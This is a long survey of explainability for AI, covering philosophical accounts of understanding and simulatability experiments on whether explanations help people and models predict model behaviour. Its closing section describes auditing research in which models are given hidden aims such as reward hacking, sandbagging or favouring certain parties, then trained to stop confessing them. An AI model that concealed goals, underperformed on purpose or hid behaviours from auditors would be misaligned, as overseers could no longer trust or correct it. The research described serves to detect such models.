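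A list of postcodes is hardly a theory in the physicist's sense, but de Regt and Victor Gijsbers no longer require a theory in a later version of the account, which Hubert describes. They allow any representation, including a model or a diagram, if its users find it intelligible and it is reliably successful. It can succeed by making correct predictions, guiding practical work or helping scientists develop better science.

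Someone who has only explanation C, the printout of every weight, is almost as badly off as someone with an oracle, because nobody can foresee a decision by reading the weights. Explanation B is much easier to use, though how easy may depend on its form. If it lists 300 postcodes, an auditor might get little from the list but see at once from a map of them that the network refuses people who live near the docks. The list and the map have the same content, which is presumably why CIT1 mentions representations.

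Theories of training are closer to the examples from physics, since an engineer can use one to predict, without running anything, that too high a learning rate will make training unstable. But she then understands the training, not the finished network's decisions.

### Páez on understandable AI

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez uses de Regt's work to argue that researchers should stop trying to define explanation and aim for "understandable AI" instead. He first rejects Erasmus and colleagues' claim that standard accounts of explanation apply to neural networks. For example, Hempel required laws to be general, but a description of a trained network is a long list of particular facts about its weights.

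Páez also argues that nobody can verify which weights a network uses, because many different sets of weights predict equally well. This seems mistaken. The training data don't determine a unique set of weights, but engineers who have the network can read its weights directly. They may still not understand them, which is all Páez needs for his positive proposal.

In that proposal, a person understands a model to the extent that she grasps how its important features work together well enough to use that knowledge successfully, for instance to work out what would happen in a different case, improve the model or exploit its weaknesses. Páez thinks surrogates are particularly good for this. For example, the user of a decision tree can follow another branch to see what would have changed the outcome. He regards designing a surrogate, and using one correctly, as evidence that someone understands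 the model it approximates.

He is less impressed by explanations of single decisions. Suppose the bank tells an applicant that the network would have accepted her if she had lived at a different address. She learns how to change the decision, but not why her address counted against her or whether her sister across the river would also be rejected. She needs some generalisation to reason about other cases.

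One of Páez's examples is a short list of if-then rules that Benjamin Letham and colleagues developed to estimate the risk of a stroke. It is about as complex as the scoring systems that doctors already use, and it predicted about as well as some more complicated methods. A list of rules can therefore be both accurate and easy to use. But Letham's team trained the list to predict strokes, not to imitate another model, so a doctor who can use it understands the list itself. If she used a list as a surrogate for another model, she would also need evidence of its fidelity, because she could reason skilfully with the list and still be wrong about the model.

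Like de Regt, Páez holds that the right explanation depends on the context. A scientist may need a detailed account of causes, while other users may be better off with a small decision tree that has only a few variables. He doesn't say exactly what these surrogate models should look like, and he admits that researchers rarely know the full causal structure they would need.

### Foreseeing what a model will do

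De Regt's account implies a test in which people who have learned to use an explanation try to predict the direction and kind of a model's behaviour in new situations without running the model. Suppose a recession lowers everyone's income in the bank's city but nobody moves house. Someone who reasons with explanation A, which cites low incomes, expects more refusals. Someone who reasons with B correctly expects no change. Neither has to calculate how many people the network will refuse.

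The participants need time to practise, just as physics students do, or the test may only show that the explanation is unfamiliar. The situations must be new, because otherwise people can rely on memory. Researchers would also need a comparison group without the explanation, because people can often guess what a model will do from common sense. Researchers have tried tests of this sort in simulatability experiments. Páez cites one in which saliency maps gave people very little help in predicting a network's answers for new images.

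The test differs from asking only for correct outputs. With enough time, a clerk could follow a surrogate's 500 rules line by line and get every decision right without understanding what the rules do as a whole. To find out whether the surrogate is intelligible to him in the sense of CIT1, we would have to stop him from working through the rules, perhaps by limiting his time or asking about broad changes such as the recession.

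A poor result is harder to interpret. Lawler argues that CIT1 can't test whether a theory is intelligible, because it gives only a sufficient condition, and that foreseeing consequences is better seen as a sign of intelligibility. An engineer who needs pencil and paper to predict anything might still use an explanation to find a fault in the network. The result also depends on who takes part. Engineers might do well with a circuit diagram that an applicant wouldn't understand, so the bank can learn little from their success about what applicants could do with it.

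## Simulatability: can someone predict what the model will do?

Machine-learning researchers also use prediction as a test of understanding, although they started from a stricter idea than de Regt's. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton (2016) separated two meanings of "interpretable". A model may be transparent, which means that people understand how it works, or people may be able to get useful explanations of its outputs afterwards, which he called post-hoc explanations. He then distinguished three levels of transparency.

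- Simulatability applies to the whole model. A person should be able to take an input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, go through every calculation needed to reach the output.
- Decomposability applies to the parts. Every input, parameter and calculation should have an intuitive meaning, as when one question in a decision tree asks whether a patient's blood pressure is over 150.
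- Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure. For a linear model, which adds up weighted features, we can prove that training will settle on a unique solution. We have no such proof for deep networks.

Zachary Lipton used these distinctions to question the common claim that some types of model are interpretable by nature. A decision tree with thousands of branches can be harder to follow than a small neural network. The weights of a linear model can also be harder to interpret than they look. In a model that predicts flu, the weight for vaccination could be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

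He also pointed out that people aren't transparent at any of these levels. We can't trace the calculations in a colleague's brain, yet we learn from the reasons she gives. So post-hoc explanations may be useful even if they don't tell us how a model works.

Simulatability can mean that a person can keep the whole model in mind, or only that they can work through any one prediction. These differ because a large model may need little work for each prediction. Suppose the bank replaced its network with a decision tree that takes each applicant through ten yes-or-no questions. A clerk could reach any decision in ten steps, but the tree could have 1,024 endings, too many to keep in mind at once.

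De Regt's criterion CIT1 instead requires that people can foresee roughly what will happen without an exact calculation. The clerk could work out the decision for any applicant and still not know how a recession would affect refusals. An auditor with a map of the refused postcodes could say immediately, even though she couldn't do any of the network's calculations. Zachary Lipton's criterion therefore requires a fairly simple model, while de Regt's can be met with a good description of a complicated one. Most experiments record only whether a prediction was right, so a good score could come from either kind of skill.

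### Measuring the gain from an explanation

Most researchers now use "simulatability" more loosely than Zachary Lipton did. They mean how well someone can predict a model's outputs, usually with the help of an explanation, without having to follow the model's own calculations. The person or program that makes the predictions is called the simulator.

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed two kinds of test in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). In forward simulation, the simulator sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, as researchers now usually run it, the simulator sees an input, its output and an explanation, then predicts the output for a changed input. For example, after reading why the bank's network refused an applicant who lives near the docks, the simulator might predict what the network would do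 if she moved across the river.

The usual score is the gain in accuracy:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

The second term takes out what people could have guessed without the explanation. Most people would expect a bank to refuse applicants with low incomes. In the loan example, that guess is right for 95 of the 100 applicants, so a simulator who scores 95% after reading explanation A, which cites low incomes, may have learned nothing from it. With explanation B, which cites the postcodes, she would score 100%.

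The gain from explanation B is only 5 points, because the guess left so little to improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, deal with this by dividing the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

B now scores 0.05/0.05 = 1, and A still scores 0. A negative score means the explanation made predictions worse. But the normalised score becomes unstable when the baseline is high. Here it depends on only five applicants, so one lucky guess would change it by 0.2.

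An explanation can also raise the score by giving away the answer, which researchers call leakage. If the bank's explanation of a decision begins "We refused this applicant because", a simulator can predict that decision without reading the rest. Deleting those words may not be enough, because any list of financial problems suggests a refusal. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), Peter Hase and colleagues proposed checking whether a simulator can guess the output from the explanation alone. They calculate the gain separately for cases where it can and cases where it can't, then average the two. Counterfactual simulation also reduces the problem, because the simulator has to predict the output for a different input from the one explained.

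### Early experiments

In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal ran both kinds of test on people, comparing five explanation methods on text and tables of data. Participants predicted a model's outputs before and after they saw explanations. The explanations clearly helped in only two cases. LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, helped people with tables, and a method that compares an input with typical examples helped in counterfactual simulation. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much they helped.

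Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested something closer to Zachary Lipton's original idea in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). In a series of experiments, they showed 3,800 people models that estimated apartment prices from either two or eight features. Only some participants saw how the model calculated its estimates. Those who saw the calculation of a two-feature model were best at predicting its estimates. However, people who saw a model's calculation were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.

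In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2024), Yanda Chen and colleagues then applied counterfactual simulation to language models' explanations of their own answers. They had language models write follow-up questions and checked whether a simulator could infer the model's answers to them from its explanation. The explanations often led to wrong predictions, and the more convincing ones were no more reliable.

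Mayne and colleagues have two criticisms of this design. Chen's team measured simulators' accuracy only when they had explanations, so the results don't show how well they would have done without them. Some follow-up questions also depended on beliefs that an honest explanation of the first answer had no reason to mention. In one example, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. The follow-up asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, the simulator has to know how much the model thinks a dollar bill weighs.

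### People and language models as simulators

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) reports a test with 28 volunteers. The questions were yes-or-no puzzles that require general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a follow-up. They then predicted it again with GPT-4's explanation also shown.

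Accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Participants' average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a 1-to-5 scale. Since everyone saw the explanation second, some of this increase may have come from thinking about the same question twice. But if the explanations caused most of it, they mainly made people surer of predictions that were hardly better than before. Hong and Roth acknowledge that the sample was too small to measure small effects reliably.

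The results also depended on the type of follow-up question. When the follow-up added background facts to the original question, the explanation raised accuracy from 0.76 to 0.82. When it reversed an assumption, for instance by following a question about the king of France with one that supposed France had a president, people did worse than a coin toss without the explanation (0.36) and with it (0.40). When language models wrote the follow-ups, the explanations made almost no difference.

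Participants' written reasons suggest when explanations help. People did well when GPT-4's explanation contained a rule they could apply to the new question. One participant read that a national programme offers free or cheap school lunches to eligible pupils, and used this to predict GPT-4's answer about guaranteed lunches. Other explanations had persuasive details that didn't settle the new question. For example, one participant reasoned that because GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, it would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth found that details like this sometimes led people to abandon a correct prediction.

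Hong and Roth gave the same task to two language models and got much larger gains. Averaged over the conditions, accuracy rose by about 0.31 for the weaker model and 0.15 for the stronger one. They also recorded how often the models guessed, and part of the gain may come from the models guessing more often once they had an explanation. Hong and Roth suggest that the stronger model gained less because it already predicted many answers without help. In a follow-up that added background facts, for instance, the stronger model's accuracy without an explanation was 0.627, compared with 0.405 for the weaker model.

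Explanations also made the language models less likely to predict that GPT-4 would repeat its first answer. This effect was usually largest when the first answer was wrong.

However, these models were poor substitutes for people. On the questions both answered, the models' yes-or-no predictions matched the participants' only about 60% of the time. An experimenter who used only language models would have concluded that the explanations helped a great deal, when they barely helped the people in the same study.

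*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared attributions with explanations that a model writes itself. The study used 1,204 pairs of questions about short Wikipedia passages, including some questions that the passage doesn't answer. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, predicted how each of three small models would answer the second question in a pair, with and without an explanation of the answer to the first. The table gives the percentage-point gain in exactly correct predictions when the explanation was included.

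| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence in the passage | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| That sentence, plus its most influential words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Most influential words alone | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Influential text, rewritten more fluently | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| The model's own short justification | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

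The form of an attribution affects how well it helps a simulator predict the model. Single words were almost useless without their context, and adding the influential words to the influential sentence made predictions worse than giving the sentence alone. Fluent rewriting also lost most of the benefit. For users who want to predict a model, a plain template that quotes the sentence seems better than a more readable summary.

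Step-by-step reasoning did best, but most of the improvement wasn't specific to the model that wrote it. Hong and Roth gave GPT-5 mini one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, about three quarters as much.

One of their examples suggests why. For a question about the founding date of the Office of Eastern Medicine, GPT-5 mini first predicted that the model would answer 1890. After seeing reasoning that included the remark that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, it correctly changed its prediction to "no answer". But the remark is a fact about the passage that any careful reader could have supplied.

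This may also explain why the two studies disagree about reasoning. The January study found step-by-step reasoning no more useful than a short justification. In the June study, both questions in a pair were about the same passage, so a model that discussed the passage at length was likely to mention something relevant to the second question. The general-knowledge questions had no shared passage.

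### More favourable results

Mayne and colleagues present the best evidence that language models' explanations of their own behavior help to predict what they will do. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. In one dataset, the model had to say whether a patient had heart disease, given details such as age, sex and type of chest pain. The second case in each pair was usually a real one from the same dataset that differed from the first in at most two features. Using real cases avoids the medically implausible patients that appeared when earlier researchers invented the changes.

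Five other language models served as simulators. Explanations improved their accuracy in predicting all 18 models, by between 3.8 and 10.8 points. The normalised gain was between 11% and 36.5%, so the best explanations removed about a third of the simulators' errors. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the models being predicted didn't always give the same answer to the same question. A simulator that knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question could have reached a normalised gain of only 78%, compared with the 36% that the simulators reached with explanations.

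These results may be better than those from January partly because, in these tasks, an explanation of one answer is more likely to apply to the next. If a model's explanation gives a patient's age as a major factor, we can use that to predict its answer for the next patient. An explanation of why Aristotle had no laptop probably won't help us predict the answer to the next question. But Mayne and colleagues didn't test any people, so we don't know whether patients or doctors would benefit as much as the simulators did.

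Some explanations are also bad in ways the averages don't show. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five simulators make the wrong prediction after reading it. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest model and about 6 to 9% for the larger ones they list. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, though anyone who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would go straight again.

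In the income dataset, explanations were more likely to be highly misleading when the second person had a different education or occupation, but not when race, sex or age had changed. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant features, rather than tending to hide bias. Results were worst for moral dilemmas, with a normalised gain of 6%, and best for diabetes, with 43%.

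They also checked whether a model's own explanation is better than an outsider's by replacing each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell only slightly. The largest fall for any family of models was from 35.9% to 31.7%, for OpenAI's GPT-5 models.

Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. The difference was consistent across model families, but outsiders' explanations still provided around nine tenths of the benefit. That benefit still has value, since two models that give the same answer may well have similar reasons. But a simulator can gain a lot from an explanation whose author had no access to the model.

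In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) use simulatability to train models as well as to test them. They reward a model when its written reasoning lets a simulator predict its answer to a changed question. In one set of experiments, they added a cue to the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. The simulator read the model's reasoning and predicted what the model would answer without the cue. To do well, the model could still follow the cue, but its reasoning had to show when the cue had changed its answer and not attribute the answer to the cue when it hadn't.

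Ordinary accuracy would be a poor score here. The cues they used in training changed the answers of one model, gpt-oss-120b, on about 35% of the questions in a standard test of knowledge. A simulator that always assumed the cue had made no difference would be right 65% of the time, but would never detect the cue's influence. Hase and Potts therefore used

score = √(*d* × *c*),

where *d* is the share of influenced answers that the simulator detects, and *c* is the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly clears. The lazy simulator gets √(0 × 1) = 0.

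On this score, training improved results by about 35 points. Hase and Potts then tried more varied changes, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most. They kept only questions on which the model and the simulator disagreed about the right answer, so that the simulator couldn't succeed by answering the question itself. On these questions, training improved accuracy by only about 2 points. The improvement also didn't carry over to cues that argue against an answer instead of for it. The large gain seems to come from teaching a model to report one kind of influence that the experimenters already knew about. That is much more useful to a monitor looking for that influence than to someone who doesn't know what to look for.

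### When the simulator is already good

If a simulator can predict a model fairly well without help, a poor explanation is more likely to make its predictions worse. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found this with explanations of unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations. Their system, CHIVE, looks for odd responses from a language model and edits the prompt to find their causes.

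In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B described a short piece of code that produces a random number, and gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. The code used the names "max" and "min" for two quantities that weren't a maximum and a minimum. When CHIVE changed the names to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in one of 30 responses. A simulator who sees the original conversation has to judge whether changing the names would make a difference.

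Karvonen and colleagues trained models on thousands of such investigations to explain their own behaviour, then gave the explanations to simulators of different strengths. The explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour, and these claims were often wrong.

The same explanations could help a weak simulator and hurt a strong one. Suppose they lead to the right prediction 65% of the time, and every simulator follows them. A simulator that would have been right 55% of the time without them improves by 10 percentage points, while one that would have been right 75% of the time loses 10. The strong simulator can avoid this loss only if it can tell which explanations to ignore. So an explanation's usefulness depends on who uses it, and a result from weak simulators may reverse with stronger ones.

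Karvonen and colleagues also tested three tools that read a model's internal activity.

- Sparse autoencoders separate the activity into features, each with a short description.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes the activity in ordinary sentences.
- Activation oracles are models that answer questions about another model's activity.

The simulator in the main tests was a strong language model, Claude Opus 4.8, which could use a tool up to five times for each prediction. None of the tools made it more accurate than it was with the conversation alone. The result was the same for simulators from two other companies, and trying to find better instructions for using the tools did not change it.

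The tools' outputs usually included both the prompt feature that mattered and the behaviour it caused, but almost never connected them. For the natural-language autoencoder, Karvonen and colleagues found an explicit statement of the cause in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour. In the random-number case, a simulator might learn that the model represented names that suggest limits, but still have to guess whether those names caused the mistake.

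This is a serious negative result, but it covers only tools that read a model's activity. The simulators were not allowed to change the prompt or the internal states, because that would have let them run the experiment instead of predicting its result. Mechanists, who rely on interventions, can fairly say that the test excluded their main method.

Karvonen and colleagues had more success when they trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their behaviour. The training helped a lot, even on types of conversation that weren't in the training data. But a different model trained on the same records predicted the behaviour just as well, which goes against the idea that models have special knowledge of themselves. Mayne and colleagues did find a small advantage, but they tested explanations that models gave without such training.

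Poché, Jourdan and colleagues examined what language models do when they act as simulators (*Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, September 2026). The simulators received explanations and examples of a classifier's decisions, then had to predict its decisions on new texts. The classifiers sorted texts, for example by the profession of the person in a short biography or by whether a film review was positive.

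The classifier was wrong in half of the test cases, so a simulator that gave the correct label for every text would have scored 0.5. But on several datasets, simulators scored above 0.7 when given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no explanations or examples. To reach 0.7, a simulator has to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Language models apparently misclassify some of the same texts as the classifiers do.

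Explanations of several kinds improved these scores only a little. Poché and colleagues suggest that simulators mostly classify the text themselves and pay little attention to the explanation. This fits the results for a classifier that had to tell dentists from physicians and surgeons. One explanation method described the "dentist" class with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", and another used less relevant words such as "professor" and "faculty", but simulators scored 0.712 on average with either method.

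They don't claim to have proved that simulators ignore explanations. The clearest gains came from a dataset with classes that were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, so the simulators couldn't rely as much on their own judgement. All the simulators were fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and had to answer without reasoning first. Larger ones might make better use of explanations, though they might also need them less.

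One remedy is to hide the names of the classes. If the possible outputs are "Class 0" and "Class 1", the simulator can't answer by reading the biography and naming the profession. It has to work out what each label means from the examples and explanations. But an explanation can then help just by revealing the class names, which is another form of leakage. Poché and colleagues invented an explanation that gives only the name of each class, such as "surgeon" for Class 0. It did better than all the real methods they tested that explain a classifier's decisions through concepts.

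The word "surgeon" accurately describes Class 0, which is useful to someone who doesn't know what the class means. But it doesn't explain how the classifier recognises surgeons, or when it mistakes a dentist for one. Banning class names from explanations wouldn't solve the problem, because "operates on patients" would reveal the same information.

### What a good test needs

If the bank wants to find out whether explanation B, the list of refused postcodes, helps its staff predict the network's decisions, it should test them on many applicants like the five unusual ones in its file, whose income and postcode point to different decisions. Ordinary applicants are a poor test because staff can already predict those decisions using common sense. Poché and colleagues similarly recommend including extra cases in which the model is wrong. The bank should report the results for ordinary and unusual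 applicants separately, because accuracy on a deliberately difficult set doesn't show how accurate the staff would be on a normal day.

For counterfactual simulation, the changed applicants should be realistic and fairly close to the original. Mayne and colleagues' limit of two differences is a reasonable starting point. If the changes are too small, we don't learn whether the explanation covers combinations of features. But we may be testing the staff's knowledge of things the explanation was never meant to include if the changes are too large.

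One group of staff should make predictions without any explanation. Another should receive a control explanation, such as a plausible account by someone who saw the decision but knows nothing about the network. If this account helps as much as explanation B, the staff may have benefited from thinking more carefully about the application rather than from learning how the network works. If the outputs have unfamiliar labels, the bank also needs a control group that is told only what the labels mean. Each group should have different people, so that nobody does better with an explanation just because it was their second attempt.

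The simulators should be like the people who will use the explanation. Given how often people and language models disagreed in the January study, the bank can't test a program to learn how its staff would do. But some explanations are meant for programs, as when one language model monitors the reasoning of another. For these, testers should use several simulators, some of them strong, and report each one's results. If the developers have trained a model to satisfy a particular simulator, they should test it with a different one.

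The bank also needs to know how often an explanation turned a correct prediction into a wrong one, and whether people were more confident when it did. An explanation that corrects eight predictions and spoils six has the same average gain as one that corrects two and spoils none, but the first is more dangerous if the staff trust it. If the network's decisions vary from one run to the next, the bank should measure that variation too, so that it doesn't attribute unavoidable errors to the explanation.

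## Understanding as being able to do things with the model

Someone who understands a machine can usually do more than predict what it will do. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, argues that understanding is an ability, which people can show by controlling a thing, anticipating its behaviour or explaining it to others. Control includes repairing the thing and building a new one. The more faults a person can repair, and the more varied the questions she can answer, the better she understands it. None of these abilities is a perfect test of understanding. Nobody can intervene in past events, for example, however well they understand them, and a mechanic might fix an engine without being able to say what she knows about it. Ylikoski thinks that understanding in science does require being able to put that knowledge into words.

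People judge their own understanding badly, which is one reason to test what they can do. Ylikoski describes experiments in which Frank Keil and colleagues asked people to rate how well they understood various devices. The participants then tried to explain the devices in detail, answered questions that experts considered central, and read an expert's explanation. After each step they rated their original understanding again, and the ratings kept falling. People were much better at judging how well they knew facts, procedures or stories. So if an engineer says she understands the bank's network, we should ask her to explain it before we believe her.

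### Explaining, manipulating and asking "what if?"

The philosopher Alison Hills lists abilities that make up understanding why something is so. Suppose *p* is true because *q* is true. Someone who understands why *p* can explain it, can do the same in similar cases, and can conclude that *p* when she learns that *q*. Sullivan's *Understanding* (2017) quotes Hills describing this as having the relationship between *p* and *q* "under your control". Sullivan adds knowing what to change to prevent the outcome, an ability that other philosophers mention.

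We can turn these into tasks for someone who is studying the bank's network.

| Ability | Task |
|---|---|
| Explain why *p* | Say why the network refused this applicant |
| Explain similar cases | Say why it refused another applicant, whose case nobody has explained to her |
| Conclude *p* from *q* | Given a new applicant's postcode, say what the network will decide |
| Prevent *p* | Name a change that would have led the network to accept the applicant |

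Sullivan uses a house fire to illustrate the difference these abilities make. A fire marshal tells the owner that old nine-volt batteries sparked and set fire to their box, and that tape over the tops would prevent this. The owner tells his young daughter only that the house burned down because old batteries caught fire. She knows the cause, but has no idea how a battery could start a fire. An applicant who hears only that her postcode counted against her is in a similar position if she can't tell whether an address on the next street would have been better.

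On Daniel Wilkenfeld's account, as Kelp (2015) reports it in *Understanding Phenomena*, a person understands an object if she could make small changes to her mental representation of it that would let her draw useful conclusions about the object or manipulate it effectively. How useful the representation has to be depends on the context. Primary school teachers discussing an exam might correctly say that a pupil understands the geography of Scotland, but a committee choosing a professor of geography would be wrong to say so of the same person.

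Suppose an auditor pictures the refused postcodes as a strip along the docks. When she hears that the retrained network now accepts people from the northern end, she can shorten the strip and work out who benefits. A clerk who has memorised last month's decisions also has a representation of the network's behaviour, but making small changes to that representation won't tell him much about new applicants.

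Kelp thinks this account is too permissive. He imagines someone who invents a detailed story in which the Indian elephant evolved from pygmy elephants at the bottom of the ocean. She can adapt the story, correct small errors in it and draw many conclusions from it, yet it doesn't help her understand how elephants evolved. Wilkenfeld could answer that a false story won't support effective inferences. But Kelp adds that the story might happen to be true. All her conclusions would then be right, so testing her abilities wouldn't reveal that she had made everything up. Kelp concludes that understanding requires knowledge.

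Wilkenfeld's later paper, *Muddy understanding* (2017), treats accuracy and ability as separate measures of how good someone's understanding is. This distinction fits the explanations of the bank's network quite well. Explanation C, the printout of every weight, does well only on accuracy, while a rough sketch of the strip along the docks may be wrong about a few streets but still very useful.

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, in *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, hold that understanding is the ability to make correct what-if inferences. They rely on James Woodward's view that an explanation, unlike a mere description, covers what would happen if things were different. In the loan example, the statement that most applicants with low incomes were refused correctly describes the bank's file, but it doesn't settle whether the network would have accepted a particular applicant if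 she had earned more and stayed at the same address. Explanation A, which cites low incomes, is misleading on that question, while explanation B, which cites postcodes, gives the right answer.

On this account, a person understands more if she can make more correct what-if inferences and make them more precisely, though some inferences matter more than others. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski suggest measuring what an aid such as an explanation contributes by comparing the inferences people can make with and without it. Simulatability experiments do this for one kind of inference. They also suggest checking whether the aid gives people false beliefs about their own abilities. Hong and Roth's volunteers would have done badly on that check, because their confidence rose far more than their accuracy.

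Verreault-Julien, in *Understanding With Models*, objects that not every correct what-if inference is explanatory. Something that predicts well also lets us answer what-if questions in a sense, even if it explains nothing. Explanation A, for instance, usually gives the right answer when we ask what the network would decide if the next applicant in the file had a low income. He suggests that Kuorikoski and Ylikoski could count only certain inferences towards understanding, perhaps those about the effects of interventions, as Woodward does, or accept that a person may gain some understanding from inferences that don't explain.

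The first option seems better for testing explanations of AI models. We can ask what would happen if someone changed only the applicant's income, then make the change and check the answer. People who have only learned which features go together will get many of these questions wrong.

### What the investigator is allowed to use

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski focus mainly on scientific models such as Schelling's checkerboard. They distinguish understanding the world with such a model from understanding the model itself. Someone who understands the model can derive its results and say how they would change if an assumption changed. She can also adapt it to a new situation, anticipate which ingredients will fit together, and judge which parts matter most when she applies it to the world.

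They also say that if a scientist uses equations or a computer to make her inferences, the scientist and her tools understand together. This is a problem when the thing to be understood is an AI model. An engineer who has the bank's network and a computer can answer almost any what-if question about a decision by changing the application and running the network again. If we count her computer as part of the one who understands, she seems to understand the network very well before she has learned anything about it.

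Kuorikoski and Ylikoski can reply that she has only some of the abilities on their list. Running the network gives her one answer at a time, but she may still not know which questions to ask, how to adapt the network to joint applications, or which parts of it matter most. However, better search programs could do more of this work too, so a test of ability has to specify what the investigator may use.

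Stuart sets a stricter standard in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*. He thinks this kind of understanding requires skills, which are specific to a task, can be learned and are partly under our control. The person must also be responsible for having them. On this view, an engineer who presses a button and reads out the answer may understand very little, while one who has learned to choose revealing inputs understands more, even if both use the same software.

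### Are the abilities just further knowledge?

Some philosophers think that understanding why something happened is just knowing enough about why it happened. Paulina Sliwa would say that the father understands the fire better than his daughter because he knows more. Amber Riaz suggests that someone who fully understands why *p* also knows why slightly different things are true in slightly different situations, and why those differences matter. If they are right, the tasks in the table measure only knowledge. An auditor who correctly says that the network would accept the applicant's sister across the river has shown only that she knows another fact.

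Hills replies that a person can have the knowledge without the ability. Someone might read in a book that Tibbles is a cat, that Tibbles is a mammal, and that she is a mammal because she is a cat, but might not have been able to make that connection on her own. Sliwa and Riaz can add more facts to what the reader knows, but she could have read those in the book too. De Regt and Höhl's example also supports Hills's reply. A student believes her professor's explanation of a circuit but can't say what a resistor would do in it.

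Sullivan agrees that abilities are part of understanding, but denies that this makes understanding a kind of practical know-how. Many philosophers think that ordinary knowledge also involves abilities. Someone who sees that a traffic light is red knows its colour because she can reliably tell colours by sight, whereas someone who guesses correctly doesn't know it. Sullivan argues that understanding involves cognitive abilities like this one, which differ from practical skills such as a potter's ability to make a vase. So people who think that understanding is more than knowledge need another argument.

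Kelp goes further and argues that someone could understand without being able to draw any inferences. He imagines a being who knows everything, including what follows from what, but can't make an inference or a prediction, and he thinks this being would understand everything. We can't learn much from this case about real investigators, who never know every answer and have to work some of them out.

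Kelp's own theory also uses tasks. He thinks the best possible understanding of something is complete and well-connected knowledge of it. But we can truly say, without qualification, that someone understands it if she knows enough to perform a task that the context determines. So even if understanding is knowledge, tasks can be used to decide how much knowledge is enough.

Sullivan's distinction between cognitive and practical abilities is useful for designing tests. An engineer may work out exactly which change would correct the network and then make a mistake in the code. A technician may make the change perfectly by following the engineer's instructions. Scoring only the final result would credit the technician with understanding but not the engineer, so it would be better to score the plan separately from its execution.

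### Finding what someone has planted

Testers can score a search for faults only if they know what there is to find, so they usually plant a fault in a model and ask people who don't know about it to look for it. In 2022, Julius Adebayo and colleagues used this approach to test whether explanations reveal a model's reliance on a spurious correlation, a misleading connection in its training data. They planted signals in images, trained models that relied on them, and checked whether explanation methods would alert a user who didn't know what to look for. The methods did badly, especially when the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some attributions also suggested that a model relied on a misleading signal when it did not.

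In an auditing game, investigators look for a property that others have planted in a model, such as a hidden aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two games from 2025 with human investigators. In one, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model the aim of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the way training scores a model's answers, and then trained it to conceal that aim. Three of the four teams found the aim. In the other game, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, some models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on tests than they could. Investigators who could only give the models inputs and read the outputs could not identify the ones that were sandbagging.

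Four teams are too few to compare many tools, and people can't repeat the investigation once they know the answer. Trenton Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can investigate the model Marks's team built as often as researchers like. But we still can't learn much about other cases from a single model with one hidden aim.

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models for agents to investigate. They chose 14 behaviours and planted each in four copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviours include giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, inventing citations about AI safety, and trying to make the user emotionally attached.

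They planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The others learned from 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which a fictional model, PRISM-4, had shown the behaviour. The researchers then told each model that it was PRISM-4.

At this stage, the models often admitted the behaviour when asked, which would have made the game too easy. So Sheshadri's team collected prompts that led to confessions, rewrote the answers to remove the confessions, and trained the models on the new answers. For half of the models, they used a stronger method that also treated the original confessions as examples to avoid. After this training, the models confessed much less often but still showed the planted behaviours.

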